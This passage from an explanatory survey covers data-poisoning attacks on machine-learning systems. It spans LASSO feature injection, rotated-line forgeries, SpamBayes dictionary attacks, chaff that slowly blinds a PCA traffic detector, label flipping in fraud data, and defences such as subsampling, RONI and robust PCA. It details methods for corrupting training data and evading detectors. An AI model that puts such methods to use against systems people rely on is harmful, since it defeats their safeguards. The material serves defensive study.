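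An attacker that sees none of the gene data can still add a gene of its choice by forging patients. Deng and colleagues set the penalty at 9.35 for SMK and 17 for TOX, so 10 forged patients are enough in the first dataset and 17 in the second if the attacker guesses the direction correctly. If it guesses wrong, it needs less than twice the penalty, or at most 19 and 34 patients. A company that wanted to promote one particular gene would have no use for a more unstable one, so it would need the clean data only to learn the direction and the exact number of patients to forge.

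Their second result is about classification, where the learner picks the straight line that separates two classes with the fewest training errors. The data-aware attacker works out the true line and rotates it until it misclassifies slightly fewer clean points than there are forgeries. It then places its forgeries where the rotated line gets them right and the true line gets them wrong, so the learner picks the rotated line. At a contamination rate $\varepsilon$, the resulting error rate is proportional to $\varepsilon$. An attacker without the data can cause an average error of at most order $\varepsilon^2$, because forgeries have an effect only if they happen to fall close to the true line.

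To test this, Deng and colleagues drew 1,000 training points around a random line, varied the contamination rate from 0% to 20%, and ran 20 trials. They tried three oblivious strategies:

- repeating one random point with a random label;
- adding many random points that all had the same label;
- adding many random points and tossing a coin for the label of each.

None of them had a consistent effect on the error, while the data-aware attack increased it in proportion to the number of forgeries.

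This comparison shows the value of knowing the line that separates the classes, so it is less relevant to the secrecy of the training set than it appears. The oblivious attackers knew how the points were distributed but not where the line was, so they did not fully know the population. The data-aware attack used a formula that depends only on the line and the contamination rate. A data-oblivious attacker who knew the population, including the line, could have made the same forgeries without seeing any of the training set. An attacker might learn the line from other data.

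Deng and colleagues report an even wider gap for attackers who delete records. An attacker who sees the data can remove every point between the true line and a slightly rotated one, so the learner cannot choose between them. An attacker who must pick row numbers without seeing the rows only makes the learner's random sample smaller. The broker can do more than this second attacker because it can read its own 300 loans and withhold the ones that defaulted.

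### Making the attacker's knowledge out of date

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) seems to contradict this conclusion. Blanc and Valiant compare an attacker who sees the sample before corrupting it with one who corrupts the distribution before sampling, and prove that a learner can make the attacker who sees the sample no more effective than the other. This holds whether the attacker adds records, removes them, changes labels or replaces whole rows. It also holds for an attacker who commits to a fixed set of forged rows, as in the data-oblivious game.

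The method is to collect many more records than the algorithm needs and run it on a random subset. Suppose an algorithm succeeds on $n$ records against a data-oblivious attacker. Blanc and Valiant have the learner collect $m$ records at the same contamination rate, pick $n$ of them at random and run the same algorithm on those. Its success rate against a data-aware attacker is then within $\tau$ of the original rate if $m$ is of the order of

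$$\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\tau^4}$$

where $d$ is the number of different values to which the attacker could change a record. For an attacker who can only flip a yes-or-no label, $d$ is 2.

A data-aware attacker can still do something that no single oblivious attack can reproduce. For example, if it can change half of a sample of fair coin tosses, it can look at the tosses and then make them all heads or all tails, whichever needs fewer changes. An oblivious attacker can't produce this even split between all-heads and all-tails samples with one corrupted coin, but it can get the same effect by tossing a coin of its own to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". If a random choice between two attacks succeeds some share of the time, at least one of the two must succeed at least that often, so the oblivious attacker could have used that one alone.

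The proof shows that something similar works in general. Blanc and Valiant imagine revealing a few records from the corrupted sample. Given these, a small random subset of the other records behaves almost like independent draws from one distribution. These few records can't carry much information about a very large sample, so this distribution is close to one that an oblivious attacker could have created within its budget. The data-aware attack therefore looks like a random choice among oblivious attacks, and one of those must work nearly as well.

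Both results can be true because they differ in what the learner can change. Deng and colleagues fix the algorithm and the dataset, and show that LASSO run on all the rows is weaker against an attacker who has seen them. Blanc and Valiant let the learner change the procedure and collect more data.

Subsampling also helps protect LASSO. Suppose the learner in the synthetic experiment collects 30,000 rows instead of 300 and trains on a random 300. The attacker sees all 30,000 and finds the irrelevant feature with the strongest chance correlation, nearly five standard deviations from zero. In a random 300 of those rows, this feature's expected correlation is only about half a standard deviation from zero. To add it to the list, the attacker would need about 117 forged rows in the subset, compared with about 40 when it knew which rows LASSO would use. However, the learner discards 99% of its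 data and can no longer detect relevant features whose effects are small.

A hundredfold increase is enough in this example, but the general guarantee requires far more. For some tasks, no method can match the oblivious case without extra data. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues proved this in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) for deciding whether the average of high-dimensional normal data is zero. Blanc and Valiant proved it for estimating how many different values a population contains.

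An auditor could estimate the number of borrowers behind a huge pool of loans by drawing loans at random and counting how often the same borrower turns up twice. With 100 million equally common borrowers, repeats start to appear after about 10,000 draws. An attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats, which makes the number of borrowers look much larger than it is. An attacker who must choose deletions before the sample is drawn doesn't know which borrowers will repeat. To withstand an attacker who sees the sample, the auditor needs more repeats than the attacker can delete, which takes a sample roughly as large as the number of borrowers.

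| Task | Records needed if the attacker hasn't seen the sample | Records needed if it has | Second figure when the first is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a normal average is zero, with forgeries added | $n$ | At least about $n^{4/3}$ | About 215,000 |
| Counting distinct values, with records deleted | $n$ | At least about $n^2$ | 100 million |
| Any task, using the subsampling guarantee | $n$ | About $n^4$ is enough, times $(\ln d)^2/\tau^4$ | 10 quadrillion, before the other factors |

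The figures ignore constants and logarithms. A lender could never collect the number of records in the last row, so the theorem doesn't certify any realistic lending model. But it is a worst-case guarantee for every task and algorithm, and many tasks need far fewer records. Blanc and Valiant recommend that practitioners try subsampling even when they aren't sure what kind of attacker they face. They also mention a later result that the equivalence fails when there are infinitely many possible records. Some tasks are then solvable against an oblivious attacker who adds records but not against a data-aware one, whatever the sample size.

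### Keeping the training set secret

Deng and colleagues see their separation as a new reason to keep training data private. Companies usually protect data for the benefit of the people it describes, and may be reluctant to do so if it makes the model less accurate. If secrecy also makes poisoning harder, companies benefit from it too. In one example, hospitals send records to a trusted server to train a shared model. A malicious hospital knows its own patients' records but not those of the other hospitals, and the system can keep the others hidden from it.

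Keeping only the sampled records secret is more respectable than hiding how a system works, because the records play much the same role as the key in a cipher whose design is public. Differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one record can influence the result, does not rely on this secrecy. Deng and colleagues point out that its protection against poisoning holds even when the attacker has seen the entire training set.

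Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data aren't much more robust than public data. That follows if the learner can collect enough extra records to make up for publishing its dataset. A hospital with 187 patients can't collect thousands more, so secrecy may be the more practical defence. The same goes for a company that is committed to one algorithm and already needs every record it has.

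How much secrecy helps also depends on the task. It barely hinders the attacker who shifts average income by 0.13 standard deviations, because that attack only requires knowledge of the population, which an outsider can often estimate from public data or summary statistics. Secrecy helps most when there are far more features than records, since the attacker then has to find one accidental weakness among thousands. It helps less for a lender with 10,000 loans and 30 features, because few of the irrelevant features will come near the threshold by chance, and an attacker who picks one at random has at least a 1 in 30 chance of choosing the weakest.

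The gene experiments suggest that partial leaks are less serious than full ones when the data are noisy. The broker sees only the 3% of the lender's loans that it supplied, so it is close to the uninformed end of the range that Deng and colleagues tested. A broker that delivers loans every month and sees what others have delivered so far would know more. Valiant's 1985 malicious-noise model describes such an attacker, who knows the earlier records but not the later ones. Blanc and Valiant show that their equivalence covers this case too.

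A lender with more records than it needs for training can also keep secret which ones it uses, instead of hiding the records themselves. If it draws a new random subset each time it retrains, and only after the brokers have delivered their loans, even an insider who has copied the whole database doesn't know which loans the next model will be trained on.

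## Corrupting a spam filter and a network monitor

Training on a secret random subset stops an attacker from exploiting chance features of the training set, but it does little against poison that would work on almost any training set. In 2008 and 2009, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, tested attacks of this kind on a popular spam filter and on a monitor for internet backbone traffic. Both experiments varied how much the attacker knew, so the results show how much that knowledge helped.

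### How SpamBayes scores an email

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or as ham, the usual name for legitimate mail. It gives each word $w$ a raw score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w) + r_H(w)}$$

Here $r_S(w)$ is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $r_H(w)$ is the same share for ham. A word that appears only in spam scores 1, and a word that appears only in ham scores 0. One or two appearances are weak evidence, so the filter pulls the score of a rare word towards a neutral value $x$:

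$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the word, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. Nelson's (2010) doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the defaults as $x = 1/2$ and $s = 1$.

To classify a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of the email's words, those with scores furthest from 1/2, and combines their scores into a message score between 0 and 1, treating each word as separate evidence. The filter labels the email ham if the message score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between. An unsure label on a legitimate email is almost as bad as a spam label, because the user has to go looking for the message.

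### Sending the whole dictionary

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would always label the attacker's emails as spam. These labels are correct, since the emails are unsolicited junk. The harm comes from the text, which in the simplest attack is an entire English dictionary. After the filter retrains on a batch of these emails, it associates every word in the dictionary with spam, including words the victim's friends and colleagues use. If the filter misclassifies enough legitimate mail as spam, the victim may turn it off, which lets all the spam through.

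The formulas show which words suffer most. Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, and the attacker adds 101 dictionary emails, for a contamination rate of 1%:

| Word | Clean emails that contain it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 3 ham, no spam | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| A word the filter has never seen | None | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| A common word | 2,000 ham, 500 spam | 0.20 | 0.23 |

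The common word's score hardly changes because 2,500 clean emails outweigh 101 forged ones. The rare word goes from good evidence of ham to strong evidence of spam, and the unseen word, which the filter used to ignore, now counts heavily against any email that contains it. Any one rare word is unlikely to be in the next email. But Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that an email will quite probably contain several, because rare words together make up a large part of ordinary writing.

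The attacker doesn't need to search for the right words. Adding a word to the attack email doesn't change the scores of the other words in it, and a higher score for one word generally can't make a message look less like spam. More words are therefore almost always better, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include as many as possible. Unlike the blind attacker of Beatson and colleagues, this attacker knows that the filter counts words, but otherwise it needs to know only the victim's language.

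Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built from the Enron corpus with added spam, at contamination rates from 0.1% to 10%. A simulated attack containing every possible word soon made the filter label all ham as spam. For more realistic attacks they used two word lists:

- the 98,568 words in the dictionary of Aspell, a spelling checker;
- the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

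At a contamination rate of 1%, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell list did significantly less damage despite being longer. The two lists share about 61,000 words, so the Usenet list's advantage came from its other 29,000, which included slang and common misspellings that appear in emails but not in dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues judged that even the Aspell list, at 1% contamination, would make the filter useless to most people.

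The figure of 1% understates how much data the attacker supplied, because each attack email is very long. At a contamination rate of 2%, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the clean emails combined, or about 86% of the words in the final training set. Because there was more forged text than genuine text, the result fits the theory of blind noise better than the share of emails suggests.

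Knowing more about the victim's mail allowed a smaller, more precise attack. Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular email, as a contractor might to stop a customer receiving a rival's bid. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid, such as the rival's name and products, and sends spam containing them. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target emails, although there were only 20. The filter still worked normally on other mail, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect anything.

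In his dissertation, Nelson also considered an attacker who can get the victim to label the attacker's messages as ham. He found that this attacker could get almost 90% of the target spam into the inbox by controlling less than 10% of the training data.

### Making an attack look like ordinary traffic

The second experiment had the opposite aim, to stop a detector from raising the alarm. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. They used data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 nodes. A flow is the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another or at the same one, so there were 144 flows. The detector received only the total traffic on each of 54 links, measured every five minutes.

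The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions, or components, were enough to describe most of the variation. The detector learns these components from a week of data. It then splits each new measurement into the part that the components can reproduce and a residual, the part they can't. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

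The attacker first sends varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the flow it will later use for the attack, which increases that flow's variance. PCA's components follow the directions in which traffic varies most, so they shift towards the flow. When the attack comes a week later, the components can reproduce much of it, and the residual stays below the threshold.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and decides at random in each five-minute interval whether to add a fixed amount of chaff. The locally informed attacker can see the current traffic on the link where it injects chaff. It adds none when traffic is below average, and more the further traffic rises above average. The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere.

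The advantage of seeing the link follows from the formula for the variance of a sum. If $x$ is the genuine traffic and $c$ is the chaff, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x+c) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(c) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,c)$$

Chaff added at random is unrelated to the genuine traffic, so their covariance averages zero, but the chaff's own variance always adds to the total. If the attacker adds an amount $\theta$ half the time, average traffic rises by $\theta/2$ and variance by $\theta^2/4$, so doubling $\theta$ quadruples the added variance. An attacker who can see the link also adds variance through the covariance term, because its chaff is highest when genuine traffic is high.

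The globally informed attacker can work out how its chaff will affect the detector, so it effectively has gradient feedback. Rubinstein and colleagues included it only to find the limits of the attack, since nobody could know future traffic. They solved a simplified version of the problem and found that this attacker should still put all its chaff on the links used by the target flow, as the weaker attackers do. Its extra knowledge helps it only to choose when to add chaff and how much to add.

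To measure the damage, they simulated an attack on every flow in every five-minute interval of the following week, which comes to 290,304 attacks for each poisoned detector. These are the results when chaff increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%:

| Attacker | What it sees | Attacks that go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 3.67% |
| Uninformed | Nothing | More than 3.67%, less than 28% |
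| Locally informed | Current traffic on one link | 28% |
| Globally informed | All links, present and future | 38% |

An attacker who saw only one link achieved about 70% of the improvement that the globally informed attacker did. The globally informed attacker could evade detection more than 90% of the time by adding about 30% extra traffic, but Rubinstein and colleagues thought the network's operators would probably notice that much.

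The 10% and the 1% in the spam experiment measure different kinds of contamination. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can insert a few records with any content from one who can alter many records, but only slightly. The spammer is the first kind. The network attacker can add a little traffic to any five-minute interval, but can't insert new intervals or remove genuine traffic.

### Raising the level week by week

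Network traffic changes, so the operators retrain the detector every week. To keep poison out of the training data, they first remove any intervals that the previous week's detector flagged. A patient attacker can get around this filter with what Rubinstein and colleagues call the Boiling Frog attack, which starts with very little chaff and increases the amount each week. The first week's chaff sets off few alarms, so most of it stays in the training data. The next detector then treats somewhat more variation as normal and lets through somewhat more chaff.

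They used the locally informed method to test schedules that increased average traffic on the target's links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 5% a week, half of the attacks went undetected after three weeks. An attacker who did all the poisoning in a single week needed about 18% extra traffic to get the same result. At 15% a week, more than 70% of attacks went undetected after three weeks, but the detector rejected a large share of the chaff at first, and the rejection rate took about a month to fall to the roughly 5% seen with the slower schedules.

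The attacker doesn't need outcome feedback for this, because it can set the whole schedule in advance without checking whether the detector has changed. Any model that retrains on data it has screened could have the same weakness, including the fraud models that banks retrain on recent transactions.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran this part of the experiment on artificial data. They had six months of real Abilene traffic, but it changed so much that PCA didn't work consistently from one week to the next even without an attacker, so they generated weeks of stable traffic modelled on one real week. They argue that stable traffic should have made the detector's job easier, since slow poisoning is hard to tell from natural drift when traffic is changing. However, the growth rates and evasion rates might be quite different on a real network.

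### Why there was no need to find a weak spot

In Deng and colleagues' theorem on attacking LASSO, a limit on the size of each forged row keeps the attacker from influencing every feature at once. SpamBayes had no such limit, so a single email in the dictionary attack could contain 90,000 words and change the score of each, and it didn't matter which words were weakest.

The network attacker had only 54 features to work with, but it could change a few of them by a large amount. It knew which flow it wanted to use, and adding independent noise always increases variance. It could therefore make progress without knowing which intervals most influenced the components.

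In both systems, each piece of poison shifts the model in the direction the attacker wants on its own, and the effects accumulate. SpamBayes adds up evidence word by word, and PCA adds up squared deviations interval by interval. An attacker without information wastes some effort on words that the victim never receives or on chaff at quiet times, but little of it cancels out the rest. Random noise in a simple average helps an attacker much less, because values that are too high offset values that are too low.

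Hiding the training data would do little to stop attacks like these. Huang and colleagues add that a defender should assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and both algorithms here were public. A limit on what one record can contribute would help more. According to Nelson's dissertation, another filter, SpamAssassin, had a rule against messages with too many unique words. He also found real emails that looked suspiciously like dictionary attacks. They contained many rare words and advertised nothing, and some repeated words, perhaps to get around that rule.

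### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much each new message harms the filter. RONI randomly samples 20 emails for training and another 50 for testing. It trains the filter once on the 20 emails and once on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares the errors on the 50. It does this with five different samples and averages the results. If the new message makes the filter noticeably worse, RONI leaves it out of the training data.

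Half the test emails were ham, so each sample had about 25 legitimate messages. Each dictionary email made the filter fail to recognize at least 6.8 more of them on average, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam email. A cut-off between these figures caught every attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the test.

RONI adds a lot of computation, since screening 10,000 emails takes 50,000 small extra training runs. It also needs emails that the attacker hasn't poisoned. A lender could screen its broker's loans the same way if it had enough loans from sources it trusted. The evidence for RONI was preliminary, and the false-alarm test covered only spam, so it didn't show how often RONI would discard useful legitimate emails.

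RONI failed completely against the attack on a single email. The words in a rival's future bid may not appear in any of the 50 test emails, so a message that targets them can look harmless. RONI also tests messages one at a time, so it could miss a group that does little harm individually but a lot together. Some users of the filter still liked the idea. On the SpamBayes mailing list that April, Justin Mason suggested implementing it, and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar intuitively when training his filter by hand.

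Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's two thresholds after each retraining. If a dictionary attack raises every email's score, ham should still score lower than spam, and new thresholds might separate them again. With the new thresholds, the filter stopped labelling ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even at a contamination rate of 1%, so the user would lose most of the benefit of having a filter.

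### Replacing variance with a median

Rubinstein and colleagues changed the learner instead of screening its data. Keeping more components doesn't help, as they had already found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). Their robust detector, which gives the 2009 paper its title, looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the largest variance:

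$$\mathrm{MAD}(r_1,\dots,r_n) = 1.486 \times \operatorname{median}_i \bigl|\, r_i - \operatorname{median}_j r_j \,\bigr|$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the middle value, scaled to match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker adds 10 to one in ten of them. The standard deviation more than triples, but the MAD increases by only about 15%. Large injections of chaff therefore tilt the components much less.

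According to Nelson's dissertation, the robust detector performed about as well as the original on clean traffic. When the locally informed attacker added 10% chaff, the robust detector's balance of missed attacks and false alarms was only slightly worse, while the original's got significantly worse. The robust detector still had a moderate weakness on one flow, the traffic that both entered and left the network at Washington.

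The main drawbacks were extra computation and design work. Ordinary PCA has an efficient exact solution, but the robust version generally doesn't, so the detector uses an approximate search over possible directions. It also needed a new way to set its alarm threshold, because the original formula relied on residuals following a bell curve and would have flagged too much normal traffic.

### Later defences

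*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) divides defences into those that remove suspicious records before training and those that use a learner that tolerates them. Later research has developed both approaches, usually for particular kinds of attack.

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) looks for poisoned emails as a group, which RONI doesn't do. The filter can model spam as two populations instead of one, so emails full of random vocabulary collect in the second and hardly affect the word statistics of real spam. The experiments used naive Bayes, a related method that also treats words as independent. As the attack grew, the undefended filter's accuracy dropped rapidly, while the defended filter's stayed at around 90%. The attack was stronger when it used only the 8,645 words, out of 19,080, that were more common in ham than in spam, so knowing the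 victim's vocabulary helped the attacker here too.

Some newer detectors have resisted poisoning without a special defence. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal readings from an industrial plant and raises an alarm when it can't. The network withstood poisoning designed to hide each of ten attacks, even though one of the two poisoning methods used gradients to optimise the poison. This result comes from one dataset, and physical processes may constrain an attacker more than internet traffic does. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning less effective but caused false alarms if it was too low. Running two detectors, one looking at shorter stretches of data and the other at longer ones, worked better than either alone because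 the attacker had to fool both.

These defences work best when poison looks different from genuine data or when each poisoned record does visible harm on its own. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that outlier detection can struggle with label flipping, because the forged records closely resemble real ones. A genuine insurance claim with the wrong label, for example, has ordinary features, whereas a dictionary email is easy to recognise on inspection.

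## Flipping labels at random in insurance fraud data

Wrong labels are hard to spot, but in theory, flipping a small share of labels at random should do limited harm to a model trained on plenty of data. An experiment on insurance fraud data reported far greater harm, and Zeng and colleagues rely on it to argue that random corruption can rival an optimised attack. However, the experiment's figures contradict one another, and most other measurements are much closer to what theory predicts.

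### What random flips do to a probability

Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that a borrower with features $x$ defaults, and suppose an attacker flips each label with probability $\rho$. A loan can end up with the label "defaulted" in two ways. Either the borrower defaulted and the attacker left the label alone, or the borrower repaid and the attacker flipped it. Adding the two probabilities gives

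$$\bar\eta(x) = (1-\rho)\,\eta(x) + \rho\,\bigl(1-\eta(x)\bigr) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\eta(x)$$

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) credits this formula to Natarajan and colleagues (2013). As long as the attacker flips fewer than half the labels, $\bar\eta$ rises with $\eta$, so the riskier of two borrowers still looks riskier in the poisoned data. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the 50% decision:

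$$\bar\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\rho)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Both sides have the same sign, so a borrower who is more likely than not to default still appears more likely than not to default. A model with enough data to learn $\bar\eta$ exactly would therefore rank borrowers correctly and make the right decisions at a 50% cut-off.

The probabilities themselves would be wrong. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the borrowers to whom it assigns a 10% risk go on to default. Suppose that 5% of the lender's 10,000 borrowers default (this share is the base rate), and that an attacker with somewhat more reach than the broker flips 500 labels at random. On average, the lender's records will then look like this:

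| | Really defaulted | Really repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as defaulted | 475 | 475 | 950 |
| Recorded as repaid | 25 | 9,025 | 9,050 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The recorded default rate rises to 9.5%, and half of the recorded defaults are false. Most of the errors are repaid loans marked as defaults, because repaid loans outnumber real defaults 19 to 1.

Lenders usually set their cut-off for default risk well below 50%. If this lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it will now reject everyone whose true risk exceeds $(0.10-0.05)/0.90$, or 5.6%. With a cut-off below 5%, it would reject every applicant, since even a borrower who is certain to repay appears to have a 5% risk. The broker could do less damage with its 300 loans. If those loans resemble the rest and the broker flips every label, the recorded default rate rises to 7.7%, and a lender with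 a 10% cut-off rejects everyone whose true risk exceeds about 7.4%.

A lender that knows its true default rate from its own accounts can undo this damage. It can calculate the flip rate from the rise in recorded defaults, here $(0.095-0.05)/(1-2\times 0.05) = 0.05$, and reverse the formula to correct each prediction. It can also check 20 recorded defaults against its payment records. If half of all recorded defaults are false, the chance that all 20 are genuine is about one in a million.

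### When random flips do more damage

These results assume that the lender has ample data, and random flips greatly increase the amount it needs when defaults are rare. Suppose the lender compares two groups of borrowers whose default rates are both close to 5%. The flips shrink the difference between the groups by a tenth and nearly double the variance of the labels, from 0.0475 to 0.086. The lender then needs about 2.2 times as many loans to compare the groups as precisely as before, so its 10,000 loans are only as informative as about 4,500 clean ones. For groups with default rates near 50%, the variance is already at its maximum, and the same 10,000 loans are as informative as about 8,100 clean ones.

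The training method also matters. Boosting builds a model by adding simple rules one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining loss. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) describes Long and Servedio's proof that a very small share of wrong labels can ruin a large family of boosting methods because of how they penalise mistakes. Let $z$ be the margin, which is positive when the model agrees with a record's label and grows with the model's confidence. AdaBoost, a boosting method, uses the loss $e^{-z}$. If the model confidently and correctly disagrees with a flipped label, at a margin of −5, that record adds about 148 to the loss, while a record the model is undecided about adds 1. Training can therefore distort the model to fit a few flipped labels.

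Other losses avoid this problem. With the "unhinged" loss, $1-z$, random flips change the average loss on a record to

$$(1-\rho)(1-z) + \rho\,(1+z) = 1 - (1-2\rho)\,z$$

This is smallest for the same model as before, because the flips only rescale the part that depends on $z$. The cancellation works for any symmetric loss, meaning one whose values at $z$ and $-z$ add to a constant. Mazuelas and Álvarez point out that methods built on such losses can be inaccurate even when labels are clean.

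The flip rate can also differ between the two classes. If the attacker flips a share $\rho_+$ of the defaults and a share $\rho_-$ of the repayments, the formula becomes

$$\bar\eta(x) = \rho_- + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta(x)$$

The best model for ranking is the same on corrupted labels as on clean ones, as long as the two shares add up to less than 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues (2015) with showing this first. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that training is certain to find that model only with a symmetric loss.

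A 50% risk cutoff stops working when defaults and repayments are flipped at different rates. Suppose the attacker again flips 500 labels, this time 250 defaults and 250 repayments chosen at random. The recorded default rate stays at 5%, so a lender watching that rate would notice nothing. But half of the real defaults are now labeled "repaid", so even a borrower who is certain to default appears to have only a 50% risk. A model that flags borrowers above 50% would flag nobody. The attacker needs to read the labels it changes, but it doesn't need a gradient or any view of the model. Borrowers are still ranked in the same order of risk, so a lender that rejects the riskiest 5% of applicants, whatever their predicted risk, would avoid most of this harm.

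### The insurance fraud experiment

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a fraud detector on a dataset of 1,000,000 insurance claims. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. They trained one forest on clean claims and another after flipping 5% of the labels.

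They reported several measures of performance. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. F1 combines the two into one score. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate claims that the model flags. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random fraud higher than a random legitimate claim, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

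| Measure | Clean labels | 5% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| F1, frauds | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| F1, legitimate claims | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.72 |

An insurer whose detector deteriorated this much would miss more than half of all frauds, and most of the claims it flagged would be legitimate. Kure and colleagues gave a margin of error for each figure and mentioned repeated runs, but didn't say how many they did. They also didn't state the base rate of fraud or the source of the claims in the text.

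It is also unclear which labels they flipped. Their methods section refers to 5% of "fraud and non-fraud labels", but their results section to 5% of "fraud labels". If 8% of the claims were fraudulent, the attacker would change 50,000 labels in the first case and 4,000 in the second. Zeng and colleagues instead describe the attack as swapping labels between random pairs of claims from opposite classes.

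None of these versions should have caused the reported collapse in a model with a million records:

- If the attacker flipped both classes at the same rate, the 50% decision should have survived.
- If the attacker relabelled only 5% of the frauds, the 50% cut-off would have fallen on claims with a true fraud probability of 53%, which would have changed very few decisions.
- If the attacker swapped pairs until 5% of all labels were wrong, the cut-off would have risen to about 72%. Recall could have fallen noticeably, but the model would also have flagged fewer legitimate claims, and Kure and colleagues report that it flagged more.

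Kure and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of a 2025 symposium on photonics and electromagnetics. They claim in the abstract that defences such as anomaly detection and adversarial training restored accuracy by 15–20% on average, but they report no test of a defence in the results section. An insurer can't tell from this work which defence to use or how well it would protect a fraud detector.

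### Three base rates for one test set

Together, the clean model's reported figures imply that about 8% of the claims in the test set were fraudulent. For every 100 frauds, the model caught 88 and missed 12. Its precision was 0.79, so the 88 catches came with about 23 false alarms, for a total of 35 errors. Its accuracy was 97.2%, so those 35 errors made up 2.8% of all claims, which means there were about 1,250 claims for every 100 frauds.

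In general, with base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and precision $P$,

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

For every 100 frauds, the poisoned model missed 53 and raised about 77 false alarms, or about 130 errors in total. It was wrong on 25.5% of claims, so the base rate of fraud must have been about 20%. A single test set can't have both this base rate and the other one.

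The false-positive rate provides two more ways to work out the base rate, and neither agrees with the first:

| Figures used | Base rate implied by the clean model | Base rate implied by the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and recall | 8% | 20% |
| Precision, recall and false-positive rate | 2% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy, recall and false-positive rate | 20% | 45% |

The margins of error are too small to explain this. Even if every figure is as far off as its margin allows, accuracy, precision and recall imply a base rate of 6% to 10% for the clean model and 17% to 22% for the poisoned one.

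Randomly flipping 5% of the test set's labels would have raised its base rate only from 8% to about 12%. Reaching 20% would have required flipping about 14% of the labels. Flipped labels also cannot explain why the three estimates for the clean model differ, since that model's labels were supposedly untouched. At least one of the reported figures must therefore be wrong or come from different data.

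### Flipped labels in the test set

Kure and colleagues describe loading and cleaning the claims, simulating the poisoning, and then splitting the data into training and test sets. If they worked in that order and scored the model against the flipped labels, its scores would have fallen even if the poisoning had not damaged the model.

Suppose 800 of 10,000 test claims are fraudulent, and a good detector catches 704 of them and raises 187 false alarms. Flipping 5% of the labels at random relabels 40 frauds as legitimate and 460 legitimate claims as fraudulent, so 1,220 claims are now labeled fraudulent. The detector flags about 669 of the 760 real frauds among them and about 9 of the 460 mislabeled claims. Its measured recall falls from 88% to 56%, although its predictions haven't changed.

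AUC falls for the same reason. Let $a$ be the share of recorded frauds that are really legitimate, and $b$ the share of recorded legitimate claims that are really frauds. In some pairs of claims the flips have reversed the two labels, and in others both claims really belong to the same class, so the model can only guess which should score higher. Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\text{measured AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(\text{true AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

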